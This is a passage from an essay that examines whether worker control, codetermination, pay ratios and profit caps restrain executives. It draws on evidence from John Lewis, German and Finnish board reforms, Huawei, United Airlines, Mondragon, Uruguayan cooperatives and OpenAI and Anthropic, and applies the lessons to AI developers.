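In October 2023 White announced that she would not seek a second five-year term, which made her the shortest-serving chairman in the company's history. Her predecessors had each served between 13 and 26 years. The vote may have contributed to her decision, but so may the company's losses. A chairman of an ordinary listed company with the same results might well have left sooner.

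Her departure did not give employees more say over who led them. The deputy chairman oversaw the search for a successor and the board had to approve the outcome, according to Furniture News' *JLP chair to step down at end of five-year term* (2023). Jason Tarry took over in September 2024. White had created a separate post of chief executive in 2023, but a month after Tarry arrived the company said it would scrap the post. Tarry would lead both the board and the day-to-day running of the group, Alliance News' *John Lewis Partnership to scrap chief executive role next year* (2024) reported. This gave the chair more power than the role had when staff representatives voted to condemn the company's performance less than two years earlier.

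The stake sale is the more convincing case of restraint. It would have required a change to the constitution, and the trustees had to be satisfied with the plan before the council could vote on it (Retail Gazette, *John Lewis Partnership trustees could block dilution plans*, 2023). Former directors also protested publicly. On the day of the confidence vote, White told the council that there was "absolutely no question of a demutualisation" and that any outside money would have to be consistent with the settlements that had given the company to its staff. In its March 2026 results, John Lewis Partnership (2026) still planned to fund its investments itself.

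Nobody can say how much of this was due to the trustees' power and how much to the outcry. But the sale needed the consent of people whom employees had elected, so those who objected could press people with the power to refuse it. On everything else, the council behaved much as one would expect of employees who mainly want to protect their income. It objected to a year of losses without a bonus but backed the strategy.

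### Worker directors on ordinary boards

John Lewis and Mondragon are single cases whose founders chose an unusual structure. Codetermination laws allow a fairer test because the law decides which companies must have worker directors. The best-known study of this kind, *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020), relies on an odd change in German law.

A German supervisory board appoints, monitors and dismisses the executives, sets their pay, and often has to approve large investments. Until 1994, almost every stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on this board. A last-minute political compromise then abolished the rule for companies with 500 or fewer employees that incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, but kept it for older companies. As a result, similar companies that incorporated a few weeks apart, on either side of that date, have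 had different boards ever since.

Jäger and colleagues compared companies that had incorporated in the two years before the cutoff with those that had done so in the two years after it. They used social security records that cover practically every employee in Germany. Since older companies might pay more simply because they are older, they also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules did not change. If *S* is the average outcome among stock corporations and *L* the average among limited liability companies, the calculation is:

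effect of worker directors = (*S* older − *S* newer) − (*L* older − *L* newer)

The second bracket removes any difference that comes from age alone.

Worker directors had no measurable effect on wages. Jäger and colleagues estimated that companies with worker directors paid 0.4% to 2.3% more than other companies would pay similar workers, and could rule out a difference above 4%. Pay within these companies was no more equal. The companies had more fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery, and produced 2% to 8% more value per worker.

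This result is evidence against a famous objection to worker power. Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1979 that workers with a say over a firm would consume its assets, and that investors would stop providing capital. Neither happened in Germany, at least when workers had a third of the board seats. Owners also did not try to avoid the rule by delaying incorporation until after the reform, which they would have had reason to do if they had thought worker directors were expensive.

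The study provides limited evidence about executives. Investment is partly an executive decision, so the higher capital stock is a hint that worker directors affected what managers do. In a 2019 version of the paper, Jäger and colleagues also reported that companies with worker directors outsourced less of their work. That may be the closest evidence of restraint in this literature, because executives propose outsourcing and employees usually dislike it. The 2020 version concentrates on wages, though, so the outsourcing result deserves less weight.

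Neither version measures how often worker directors voted against management, whether executives lost their jobs more often, or how many proposals executives withdrew before a meeting. Accounts from inside German boardrooms suggest that most votes are unanimous. This could mean that executives settle differences with the workers' side in advance and bring only proposals that everyone can accept. It could equally mean that worker directors don't oppose proposals when they know they would lose. The chief executive is restrained in the first case but hardly at all in the second, and the minutes would look the same in both.

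The way board votes are counted supports the second reading. Suppose a supervisory board has twelve members and a motion needs seven votes. With a third of the seats, workers have four votes, so they need two of the shareholders' eight directors to join them to block a motion and three to pass one. With half the seats, as in the largest companies, they need only one for either, and if nobody joins them the chair breaks the tie. Workers with half the seats are therefore closer to being able to stop an executive than workers with a third, but the 1994 reform made it possible to test only the effect of a third.

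A 1991 Finnish law gave employees a right to representation in companies with at least 150 workers. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compares companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988, before the law, with companies that had 50 to 149. By 1997 the larger companies paid about 2% more than average, while the smaller ones paid about the average. Productivity also rose somewhat, and investment and company survival rates did not fall.

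Finnish companies negotiate with their staff over the form of representation, and most have ended up with arrangements closer to sharing information than sharing power. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) suspect that this is why the results were good. If so, Finland is evidence that listening to employees is beneficial, but it offers little evidence about what happens when employees and a chief executive want opposite things.

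Access to information still helps worker directors restrain executives. In Germany, they have the same rights to information as other supervisory board members. Even those who also sit on a works council, which deals with management constantly, have said in interviews that they learn more from the board. An employee director at an AI developer might contribute most by already knowing which safety tests had worried the staff when the chief executive presents the results.

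In the most recent review of the field, Jäger and Schoefer conclude that codetermination has little effect overall. In an earlier study with Shakked Noy, they looked at ten major reforms across 14 European countries between 1960 and 2019 and found no significant effect on wages, productivity or economic growth, though estimates for whole countries are imprecise. They also cite a 2025 study by Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke of the worker directors that large French companies had to appoint from 2015. The results were similar, even though French unions and employers get on much worse than German ones.

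Jäger and Schoefer give several reasons for these small effects. Worker directors are nearly always in a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European workplaces already consult their staff informally. Unions, labour law and fairly cooperative habits may also already deal with the problems that worker directors would otherwise raise. Workers at AI developers in the United States have few of these other protections. The European studies can't show whether a worker director there might therefore matter more than one in Germany, or might achieve nothing without the unions and works councils that support German ones.

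### Huawei and United Airlines

Employees can own nearly all of a company and still have less control over its leader than the staff of John Lewis. The largest example is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and AI chips. According to Huawei's *Corporate Fact Sheet*, 169,054 current and retired employees own the whole company. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, held just under 0.59% at the end of 2025.

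In *Who Owns Huawei?*, Balding and Clarke (2019) conclude that Huawei's employees neither own nor control the company. On paper, it has two shareholders. Ren held about 1% at the time, and a trade union committee held the rest. Balding and Clarke could not find out who sat on the committee or how its members were chosen. Under Chinese law, members of a union have no claim on its assets. The employees' so-called shares are at most contracts that entitle them to part of the profit, and employees lose them if they leave, with some exceptions for older staff. Balding and Clarke argue that Huawei might even count as state-owned if its union works like other Chinese unions, which are public bodies.

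Huawei (2019) replied at a press conference that the union holds the shares only because Chinese law does not allow a private company to register tens of thousands of shareholders. Employees buy their shares with their own money and can lose it. They also elect a commission of 115 representatives to exercise the shareholders' rights and elect the board. The legal scholar Colin Hawes largely agrees. In *Why is Huawei So Strange?*, he describes the union as a shareholder in name only and finds no evidence that the state owns the company.

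Employees would struggle to restrain Ren under the system that Hawes and Huawei both describe. Who owns the company therefore matters much less to this question, though it matters a great deal to governments that buy telecoms equipment.

- Employees elect the representatives with one vote per share, and senior staff receive more shares. A few thousand managers can therefore outweigh a much larger number of engineers.
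- 32 of the 115 seats are what Huawei calls "default" seats. Hawes presumes that they go to senior managers automatically.
- Ren can veto increases in capital, changes to the company's governing documents and, most importantly, nominations to the board of directors and to the supervisory board.

Nearly everyone the representatives elect is also a representative. Of the 17 directors listed in Huawei's *Corporate Governance*, 16 are also named as representatives in Huawei's *Shareholders & Representatives*. So are all 15 members of the supervisory board, whose job is to oversee the directors. The commission met once in 2023.

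A founder with a veto over nominations can't appoint whoever he likes, but he can keep opponents from standing. Ren has this power with less than 2% of Huawei, whereas the founder who owned 2% of another company needed 50 votes per share to control it. Huawei's spokesman stressed that Ren uses the veto only when he has to. A founder rarely needs to use such a veto, because people stop proposing candidates they expect him to reject.

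Hawes defends the arrangement on the grounds that managers are employees too and that many Western technology companies give their founders as much power or more. Both points are fair, but the first shows how little "employee-owned" can mean, since a company in which senior managers elect one another would qualify. Hawes also notes that Huawei introduced a second veto in 2013, which lets employees with 15% of the votes block certain important decisions. If it works as written, it is a stronger minority right than most listed companies offer. Hawes does not report any case of employees using it.

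In 1994, employees of United Airlines took 55% of the shares in its parent company in exchange for pay cuts and other concessions worth nearly $5 billion over about six years. Pilots, machinists and salaried staff took part, but flight attendants did not. Although the employees held a majority of the shares, they received only three of the twelve board seats, one for each participating group. The charter alone did not give them the power to dismiss any executive.

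Unions at United Airlines helped force out two executives. In 1998 John Edwardson, the company's president and expected next chief executive, resigned after the pilots' union opposed his promotion. James Goodwin, who got the job instead, left in October 2001 after he warned staff in a letter that the airline might perish and the unions demanded his removal.

The unions at United would have had most of their strength without owning shares, because pilots are expensive to replace and can ground an airline by declining to work overtime, as many did during a contract dispute in the summer of 2000. Ownership and three board seats gave them a better view of management's plans, and perhaps made them feel more entitled to a say in who led the company. United went bankrupt in December 2002, after the attacks of September 2001 had badly damaged the whole industry, and employee ownership ended.

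AI developers resemble United more than Huawei because their researchers, like pilots, can stop the business by refusing to work, whatever the charter provides. United's employees used that power in disputes about pay, jobs and who would be easier to bargain with, which gives less reason to hope that researchers would use theirs for the public's benefit.

### Firms that choose worker control are different to begin with

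John Spedan Lewis gave his company to its staff, and Mondragon's founders gave workers the right to choose their leaders. Founders who do such things probably already dislike unchecked executive power and hire managers who accept limits on theirs. If executives in worker-controlled firms behave with more restraint than others, the founders' attitudes may explain both the restraint and the voting rules, a problem statisticians call selection.

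Comparing pay at firms with and without worker directors can be misleading. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) studied official Norwegian records in *Do employees benefit from worker representation on corporate boards?* They found that workers who move to a firm with worker directors earn more, and that their pay falls less when the firm has a bad year. But these firms also tend to be larger and to have more union members, and the whole advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for both. They concluded that employees would gain nothing from a law requiring worker directors.

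Anyone who simply compared the two kinds of firm would have credited worker directors with a difference they did not cause. The Norwegian researchers also had an easier task than anyone who studies executive power, because records show a firm's size and union membership but not its founder's character.

Selection also affects the famous cases in other ways. Books are seldom written about worker-controlled firms that managers took over, or that closed after their members quarrelled. Managers at Mondragon earn about 70% of what they could elsewhere, so those who stay presumably care less about money, and perhaps less about power. These selection effects are likely to make worker control look better at restraining executives than it would be in a firm picked at random.

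The cases still have some value despite selection. John Lewis's rules barred it from selling a stake without its trustees' consent, and they would bind a less willing chairman too. Selection matters more for how people use their powers. A chairman who believes in employee ownership may give way after a bad vote, where another would wait to see whether the council dared to dismiss him.

Selection is much less of a problem with the German reform, because the date of incorporation determined which companies had worker directors. But the reform concerns only a third of the board seats at fairly small companies. So the studies with the best methods have examined weak forms of worker power, while almost everything known about strong forms comes from firms that chose them. Jäger and Schoefer note that reforms that allow a clean comparison are rare even for minority board seats, and economists seem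 to have no similar reform to study for firms that workers control outright.

This gap matters for proposals to give employees control of an existing AI developer. If its founders wanted the change, the company would resemble Mondragon or John Lewis in at least that respect, and those firms' records would be some guide. If a government or a staff revolt forced the change on unwilling founders, the founders would have strong reason to look for ways around it. Relations at United broke down within a few years even though its executives had agreed to the buyout.

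## Do caps on pay and on profit hold?

Many worker-controlled firms limit what their leaders earn as well as what they can decide. Supporters argue that pay caps reduce inequality, which is true almost by definition while a firm keeps its cap. They also argue that caps restrain executives, because a chief executive who can't get rich from growth has less reason to take risks to achieve it. This second claim matters more for AI developers, but it is much harder to support.

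A cap on pay or profit is usually threatened when the firm needs a manager, researcher or investor from outside who can get better terms elsewhere.

### Mondragon and Ben & Jerry's

When Mondragon began in the 1950s, its highest-paid member could earn at most three times as much as its lowest-paid. The limit rose to 4.5 to 1 and then to 6 to 1 as the cooperatives grew and had to compete for managers. Over the same period, the pay of chief executives at large American companies rose from about 20 times a typical worker's to nearly 300 times.

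Accounts of the current limit differ. *Mondragon*, a book chapter about the group, says the top managers earn no more than six times the lowest pay. The encyclopedia article *Mondragon Corporation* says that ratios range from 3:1 to 9:1 across the cooperatives, with an average of 5:1. The group quotes 6:1 as its limit, but the members of each cooperative vote on their own ratio and at least one exceeds it, so the limit is better understood as a norm than as a rule without exceptions.

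Changing that norm would take a vote of the group's congress. In Too Much's *Alternate Approaches*, Mondragon executive Josu Ugarte said that if managers argued that the ratio made the group uncompetitive, it would not be easy to get the congress to agree. A manager who wants a higher limit has to persuade delegates of the members, most of whom would gain nothing from it.

Mondragon's managers give up about 30% of a market salary, while its lowest-paid workers earned about 13% more in 1991 than their counterparts at other firms in the region. Hugo Montalvo, a sales manager at one of the cooperatives, told The Christian Science Monitor (*In this Spanish town, capitalism actually works for the workers*) that he could make more at an ordinary multinational, but he likes the small town where he is raising his children. Mondragon's pay ratio has lasted among people who are attached to the place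 and have spent their careers in the cooperatives.

Ben & Jerry's had neither advantage when it needed a new leader. It adopted a ratio of 5 to 1 in the 1980s and raised it to 7 to 1 in 1990. In 1994 Ben Cohen, one of the founders, decided to step down as chief executive. The company concluded that it could not hire a good replacement at that pay, and dropped the ratio. Robert Holland, a former management consultant, took the job in 1995 on a salary of $250,000. He left in less than two years, and the company paid his successor more.

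The pay ratio at Ben & Jerry's held while the founders ran the company, because they did not need a market salary to stay. It failed the first time the company looked outside for a chief executive. It also never limited what the founders could make from their shares, and Cohen received around $40 million when Unilever bought the company in 2000.

### Who leaves when pay is more equal

A ratio that covers a whole firm can also drive away its most valuable staff. The most careful evidence comes from Gabriel Burdín's *Equality Under Threat by the Talented* (2016), which uses social security records from January 1997 to April 2010 to study worker-managed firms in Uruguay. It counts a producer cooperative as worker-managed if it had at most one hired employee for every five members. The members elect a council, which usually picks the managers. No law set a pay ratio for these firms, so the study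 covers pay scales that workers chose themselves.

Burdín first compared pay in a random sample of about 40,000 workers a month, roughly 3% of them in worker-managed firms. About 4% of the workers moved between a worker-managed firm and a conventional one. He compared these workers' pay at both kinds of firm, which removed the effect of fixed traits such as talent, and found that worker-managed firms paid 2.7% more on average.

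The gain went to lower-paid workers. At the 20th percentile of pay, workers in worker-managed firms earned 18% more than similar workers elsewhere, while at the 80th percentile they earned 4% less. These figures don't correct for fixed differences between workers, but when Burdín made that correction, the advantage still shrank as pay rose. In a summary for LSE's business blog, he suggests this may be because most members gain by voting for narrower pay differences when the median member is less productive than the average.

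He then looked at who quit, using records of every registered producer cooperative and all its workers. He ranked the members of each firm by pay and treated those above the median as the more able ones. He left out workers over 55 and people whose firm had closed, and treated those who were laid off or died as people who had not quit. His model estimates the rate at which members who are still at the firm leave it:

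quit rate of member *i* = usual quit rate at that firm × e^(β*H* + other traits)

Here *H* is 1 for a member paid above the median and 0 for anyone else, and the other traits include age, sex and the make-up of the workforce. Each firm has its own usual quit rate, which can change with how long a member has worked there, so the comparison is between members of the same firm. Burdín estimated β at 1.32, which means the better-paid members left at about 3.7 times (e^1.32) the rate of the others. When he set the cutoff at the 80th percentile instead, the ratio was 4.5.

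Burdín found in tax records for 2009 to 2012 that the best-paid fifth of workers at conventional firms were less likely to leave than their colleagues, so able people do not seem to change jobs more often at every kind of firm. He also found that people who left a worker-managed firm usually lost pay compared with those who stayed, but leavers from the best-paid fifth gained 7% to 9%.

Founding members were less likely to leave than other members, and high pay raised their quit rate by a factor of about 1.4, less than it did for others. Burdín takes this as a sign of stronger commitment, although he acknowledges that founders may also have had more to lose by leaving, because they had put more into the firm. In firms whose pay spread was one standard deviation narrower than average, the extra tendency of well-paid members to leave was about twice as large. Members also stayed longer when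 unemployment was high or when conventional firms in the same industry paid poorly, and the best-paid responded most to both.

These results call for caution. The typical firm had about a dozen workers, and transport accounted for half or more of the jobs throughout the period. The records don't include education, so "ability" means a person's place on the firm's pay scale. People also choose whether to join a cooperative, so Burdín warns against concluding that workplace democracy itself causes more equal pay. But he cites a survey of cooperatives that workers had formed from bankrupt companies, where they had less choice about joining. Pay there was as compressed as in cooperatives that started from scratch.

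A firm can survive equal pay. In other work, Burdín found that Uruguayan worker-managed firms were less likely to close than conventional ones, and studies in several countries have found worker-managed firms about as productive. These firms keep going despite losing some of their best people, but a bus cooperative can do that more easily than a company racing to train the best AI model.

The economist Ran Abramitzky found a similar pattern in Israel's kibbutzim, communities that traditionally shared income equally among members whatever work they did. He followed people between the censuses of 1983 and 1995 and found that members with more education or more skilled jobs were more likely to leave. People who joined from outside tended to have earned less than average. After a financial crisis in the 1980s, wealthier and more ideologically committed kibbutzim kept more of their equality, and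 most of the others moved towards paying members according to their work.

Kibbutz sharing was far more extreme than any pay ratio because it left no reward for higher earnings. Abramitzky's measures were also rougher than Burdín's. He had no wage scale within each kibbutz for ranking members, and he did not test whether kibbutzim lost fewer skilled members after giving up equal sharing. But his work explains better than Burdín's why some equal communities last. Members owned a kibbutz's property in common and gave up their share when they left, so members of a rich kibbutz had more to lose by leaving.

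Unvested shares work similarly at AI developers, because employees forfeit them if they leave too early. A strict cap on total pay would shrink those shares and weaken the main financial reason to stay.

### The market for AI researchers

The well-paid cooperative members in Uruguay left for gains of 7% to 9%, and a leading AI researcher could gain far more by leaving.

In the summer of 2025, Meta was recruiting researchers for a new laboratory. Sam Altman said it had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim a Meta executive disputed. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led a team at Apple, received a package worth more than $200 million. These are the most extreme cases, and reporters relied largely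 on unnamed sources for the figures, but nobody disputes that packages for a few researchers were worth at least $100 million.

The best documented pay packages of 2026 are in Anthropic's prospectus. They are for executives, because companies do not have to publish what they pay researchers. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company raised the salary of its finance chief, Krishna Rao, to $1.25 million in February 2026. It also granted him 1.86 million share units, which he receives only if he stays, and options to buy another 1.12 million shares at $17.66 each. At that price the share units were worth about $33 million. Anthropic sold its stock to the public in November at $83 a share, which made the units and options together worth about $228 million.

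Ordinary employees also hold large sums. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the options outstanding at Anthropic in June 2026 were worth $98.2 billion. That is about $18.5 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there three months later, although founders and former staff hold some of the options, and early employees surely hold far more than recent ones.

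If an AI developer adopted Mondragon's widest pay ratio, 9 to 1, and paid its lowest-paid employee $80,000 a year, nobody there could earn more than $720,000. Dario Amodei's salaries in the table come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*.

| Pay | Amount a year | Multiple of the lowest salary |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at 9 to 1 | $720,000 | 9 |
| Amodei's salary in 2025 | $654,167 | 8 |
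| Rao's salary from February 2026 | $1.25 million | 16 |
| Amodei's salary from July 2026 | $1.38 million | 17 |
| Meta's reported offer to Deitke | $62.5 million | 781 |

To match the offer to Deitke within the ratio, the company would have to pay its lowest-paid employee $6.9 million a year. Even a ratio of 100 to 1 would allow top pay of only $8 million.

The company could make the ratio look better without changing anyone's pay. If it hired cleaners and data labellers through contractors, its lowest salary would rise, and so would the limit on its highest. AI developers already rely heavily on contractors, so a ratio would have to include them to constrain top pay much, and including them would lower the limit further.

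Some staff turn down higher pay elsewhere. In July 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because it paid people at the same level the same and thought exceptions unfair. He also said that many of its staff had turned Meta down, which fits Burdín's finding about founding members. Anthropic apparently worries about losing that kind of commitment. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that it now asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

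But the Anthropic employees who refused Meta's offers held uncapped shares in a company whose value rose many times over in the following year. Their refusals are therefore weak evidence that researchers would accept $720,000 when a rival offers a hundred times as much. I expect that a strict pay ratio across the whole staff would fail at any single developer within a few years, and probably within months.

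A narrower cap on only the chief executive and a few other leaders would avoid most of this. Founders rarely leave their own companies over salary, and researchers could still earn market pay. The cap might well survive, at least until the company needed to hire an outside chief executive. It is less clear what the cap would achieve.

### A cap on salary and the motive for growth

Dario Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares in September 2026, including some options, according to Financial Express. They were worth about $20.4 billion at the offering price. A 9 to 1 pay ratio would cut his salary by $660,000 a year. A one-cent rise in the share price would add $2.45 million to the value of his holding, more than three years' pay at that limit.

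A salary cap barely weakens a founder's motive to chase growth. It might even strengthen that motive in other executives, because a company that cannot raise their salaries can give them more shares instead. Something similar happened in the United States after 1993, when Congress stopped companies from deducting salaries above $1 million from their taxable profits but exempted performance-based pay. Companies shifted towards stock options, though economists disagree about how much of the shift the rule caused.

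A cap could cover grants of shares as well as salaries. That would have prevented the two awards SpaceX made to Elon Musk before it went public. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, describes these as 1.3 billion restricted shares that depend on targets for the company's market value. One award also requires a colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. Together they could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion. Forbidding such a strong reward for growth would be a real change, but the cap would not affect shares a founder already owns, because they are now property rather than pay.

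Equal pay among leaders doesn't help either. Gerut notes that Anthropic's seven co-founders receive equal pay and hold nearly identical stakes of 1.4% to 1.5% each. This may well prevent quarrels between them, but they all still gain from a higher share price.

The hardest test of the claim that executives lose interest in growth without a fortune at stake is a chief executive with hardly any pay or shares. Altman nearly fit that description for years. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 shows that he received about $76,000, less than many of its junior staff, and he had no direct equity. He nonetheless led one of the fastest expansions in business history. He did have other reasons to want growth, since he had invested in companies that could do business with OpenAI, such as Helion, but his case is still hard to reconcile with the claim.

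Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers tend to expand companies beyond the size best for shareholders, because a larger company gives its managers more power. On this view, money is only one of the rewards of growth, and an executive whose pay is limited may pursue the others harder. Mondragon's managers are in roughly this position, since their promotion depends partly on growth. An AI developer's leaders may also believe that being first is the only way to make AI safe, and limiting their pay would not change that belief.

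Nobody seems to have measured whether executives under a pay cap take fewer risks or grow their companies more slowly than others, so the claim that a cap restrains them rests mostly on intuition. A more defensible claim is that a cap removes one temptation and may attract people who care less about money. This has some value, though nobody knows how much.

### OpenAI's profit cap

A profit cap limits the right thing, which is the amount a stake can earn. OpenAI introduced one in March 2019, when it set up a company under its nonprofit to raise money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Employees also held capped stakes.

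Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it and the cap would have no effect. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion.

Such a cap can discourage reckless gambles, but only when the investor is already near the limit. The table shows two investors deciding whether to support a gamble with even odds. The figures are multiples of the original investment.

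| Stake now | Result of the gamble | Average result without a cap | Average result with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 or nothing | 3 | 3 |
| 60 | 200 or nothing | 100 | 50 |

An investor who cares only about the average payoff supports the first gamble with or without the cap. Without a cap, the second gamble is worth 100 on average, which is more than the 60 the investor already has. With the cap, the investor can win at most 100, so the gamble is worth only 50 on average and the investor prefers to keep the 60. For most of OpenAI's early years, its investors were closer to the first case. A cap of 100 times their investment mainly determined who would benefit if the company became extremely valuable, and it barely weakened the incentive to make it so. Investors and researchers accepted the cap in large part for this reason.

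A cap of three or five times the original investment would have done much more to discourage excessive risk-taking. It would also have made OpenAI a much worse investment than its rivals, since most start-ups fail and investors count on rare, huge gains to cover their losses.

OpenAI loosened its cap on investors' profit before the cap had much effect. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that applied to the original limit of 100 times the investment, the limit would reach about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty. The company would have to grow very fast for investors' returns to reach it.

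Investors then pressed OpenAI to remove the cap entirely, first in the funding round of late 2024 and again in 2025, when the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. That sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Altman gave a different reason for removing it in a letter to staff that May. He wrote that a capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate advanced AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors.

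Altman's argument has some merit. If profits are spread among several companies, any one of them is less likely to earn the astronomical sums the cap was meant to redirect. But this argument only concerns inequality. A cap is also meant to discourage risk-taking, and that purpose matters more under competition because rivals give each company more reason to gamble. Altman also wrote the letter while tens of billions of dollars depended on the change.

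OpenAI's profit cap ended in October 2025, when investors and employees received ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The nonprofit gave up its claim to all returns above the cap and received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This may be the better deal for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, since it might have waited decades for money under the old terms, but the public loses an enormous amount if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders once imagined.

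The cap had lasted six and a half years. It failed because the company could not raise capital on those terms, just as the pay ratio at Ben & Jerry's failed because the company could not hire a chief executive under it.

### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Anthropic has never had a profit cap. Its seven co-founders have instead promised to give away most of their wealth. Dario Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay, warning that wealth could become concentrated enough to "break society". The prospectus repeats that each founder will give 80% of their personal equity to philanthropy. It describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, as Sataua (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

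The promised shares have since risen in value, to $112 billion at the offering price, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders have not said when they will give or to whom. They cannot sell most of their shares for some months, and the restrictions may last up to a year.

If they keep this pledge, it will be one of the largest acts of philanthropy ever, and it will do more to reduce inequality than any limit on pay ratios could. But it falls short of a cap in several ways as a restraint on how they run the company.

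A cap stops an owner from gaining anything beyond a certain point, but the pledge leaves each founder with 20% of every gain, however large. If Anthropic's share price rises by a dollar, Amodei's stake grows by $245 million, and he keeps $49 million after giving the rest away. At the offering price, the founders would still have about $4 billion each.

The pledge may also leave a founder's motive for growth as strong as before if the founder cares about the causes that will receive the money, such as curing diseases, because the pledged 80% can do more for those causes if it is worth more. The terms of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, a separate pool of 847 million shares set aside for giving, create the same incentive. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch put the first step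 at a price of about $124.50 a share.

Nobody can enforce the pledge. OpenAI's cap was at least part of its contracts with investors, who had to bargain for its removal. An Anthropic founder who has second thoughts can simply change the plan. The founders could make the commitment much more convincing by transferring the shares now to a foundation they don't control.

Even an irrevocable gift would leave their power intact, because Anthropic has separated the founders' control from their wealth.

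This could be an advantage, because founders who had given away nearly everything but kept their votes would have both a guardian's lack of a financial stake and a founder's knowledge of the technology, qualities that Weiss finds in different people. But if they misjudged a danger, shareholders would be no more able to outvote them than they are today.

Anthropic's employees gain voting power by pledging more to charity, whereas a founder's voting power stays the same whether or not they keep their pledge. About half of the staff take part in a programme in which the company adds up to three shares for every one they pledge. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees receive special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged.

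## Can an employee-controlled firm pay for frontier AI?

In most companies, the people who supply the money choose the managers, and the managers hire the workers. Workers could legally borrow or rent the capital and choose the managers themselves. Few do, and worker-controlled firms are rarest where each worker needs a lot of expensive equipment.

*The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me* (Dow 2025) reviews research on what deters people from starting worker-controlled firms. In British manufacturing in the early 1980s, high capital needs and volatile profits deterred new worker-controlled firms more than ordinary start-ups. A study of Italian manufacturers from 2003 to 2007 found a similar pattern. A frontier AI developer needs enormous amounts of capital and has very uncertain profits, so it is one of the least promising places to try worker control.

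### Why labour rarely hires capital

The simplest explanation is that workers don't have enough money. In models from the 1990s that Dow reviews, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis point out that workers can't easily borrow the money either, because they can't pledge their future labour as security. Lenders also charge more as a firm's debt grows, since owners with little of their own money at stake have more reason to take risks.

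Workers who invest their own savings in their firm lose both their jobs and their savings if it fails, whereas a wealthy investor can spread the same money over hundreds of companies. Bowles and Gintis conclude that worker-controlled firms pay more for capital. These firms can still compete if their members work harder and need less supervision, but only when the members are rich enough to keep the extra cost of capital down.

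Employees of AI developers are much richer than most workers. The options outstanding at Anthropic in June 2026 were worth nearly as much as the company raised when it went public in November. But this wealth consists of claims on Anthropic itself. Employees can turn it into cash only by selling the shares to outsiders, so it can't replace outside investors.

Investors may also refuse to fund a firm they cannot control. Employees never risk much more than a month's pay, because they soon leave an employer who stops paying them, but a lender hands over the whole sum at the start. Dow argues that workers who control a firm could run down its equipment, pay themselves the proceeds and default on the loan. He expects such firms to have trouble borrowing, leasing equipment and selling non-voting shares, especially in industries that need a lot of capital.

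How hard it is to fund an employee-controlled firm depends on the equipment it needs. *Why Capital Hires Labor* (Dow, 1993) predicts that investors will control firms that need specialised physical assets, and that workers will control firms that need specialised skills but only general-purpose equipment. By that test, AI developers suit worker control better than their costs suggest, because their researchers have rare skills and other companies can use the same chips. But chips lose value quickly, and the owner of a huge data centre may struggle to find another tenant big enough to fill it.

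The *horizon problem* concerns members who expect to leave. Suppose a cooperative can spend $100,000 per member on equipment that will raise each member's income by $30,000 a year for six years. At an interest rate of 5%, those gains are worth about $152,000 today, so the investment is worthwhile. But members who leave early pay the full cost and receive only some of the gains.

| Years the member stays | Value today of the member's gains | Net result for the member |
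|---|---|---|
| 2 | $56,000 | −$44,000 |
| 3 | $82,000 | −$18,000 |
| 4 | $106,000 | +$6,000 |
| 6 | $152,000 | +$52,000 |

If most members expect to leave within three years, they will vote against the equipment. A shareholder who planned to sell after three years would vote for it, because the share price would include the remaining three years of gains.

A cooperative could solve this by letting members sell their memberships. In the example, a newcomer should be willing to pay about $82,000 extra for a membership with three years of gains left. Dow notes that, in theory, a market in memberships removes many of the flaws economists used to see in worker-controlled firms. But a membership at a frontier AI developer could cost millions of dollars, which few new graduates could afford.

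In *Employee Ownership Of Firms* (1998), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann puts more weight on the cost of making decisions. Employees' interests differ more than investors' do, as at Mondragon, so they can spend a lot of time arguing, and a majority may favour itself at the expense of the whole firm. Worker control therefore works best among people who do similar work, such as the partners of a law firm, who don't give votes to their secretaries. Hansmann argues that other forms of ownership usually have the advantage where owners' interests differ more, which is common.

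At an AI developer, researchers want chips for experiments and sales staff want them for customers. If employees voted only on a few matters, such as whether to release a model, they would at least not be voting on how to divide the chips.

Dow agrees that workers' limited wealth matters, but he denies that worker-controlled firms are rare because they perform badly. In Uruguay, their closure rate was 29% lower than that of conventional firms, although the advantage came mostly from services and was insignificant in manufacturing and transport. A French study that matched firms that were similar at the start found that the two kinds survived about equally well. Another French study estimated that many conventional firms would have produced more from the same labour and capital if they had operated as cooperatives do.

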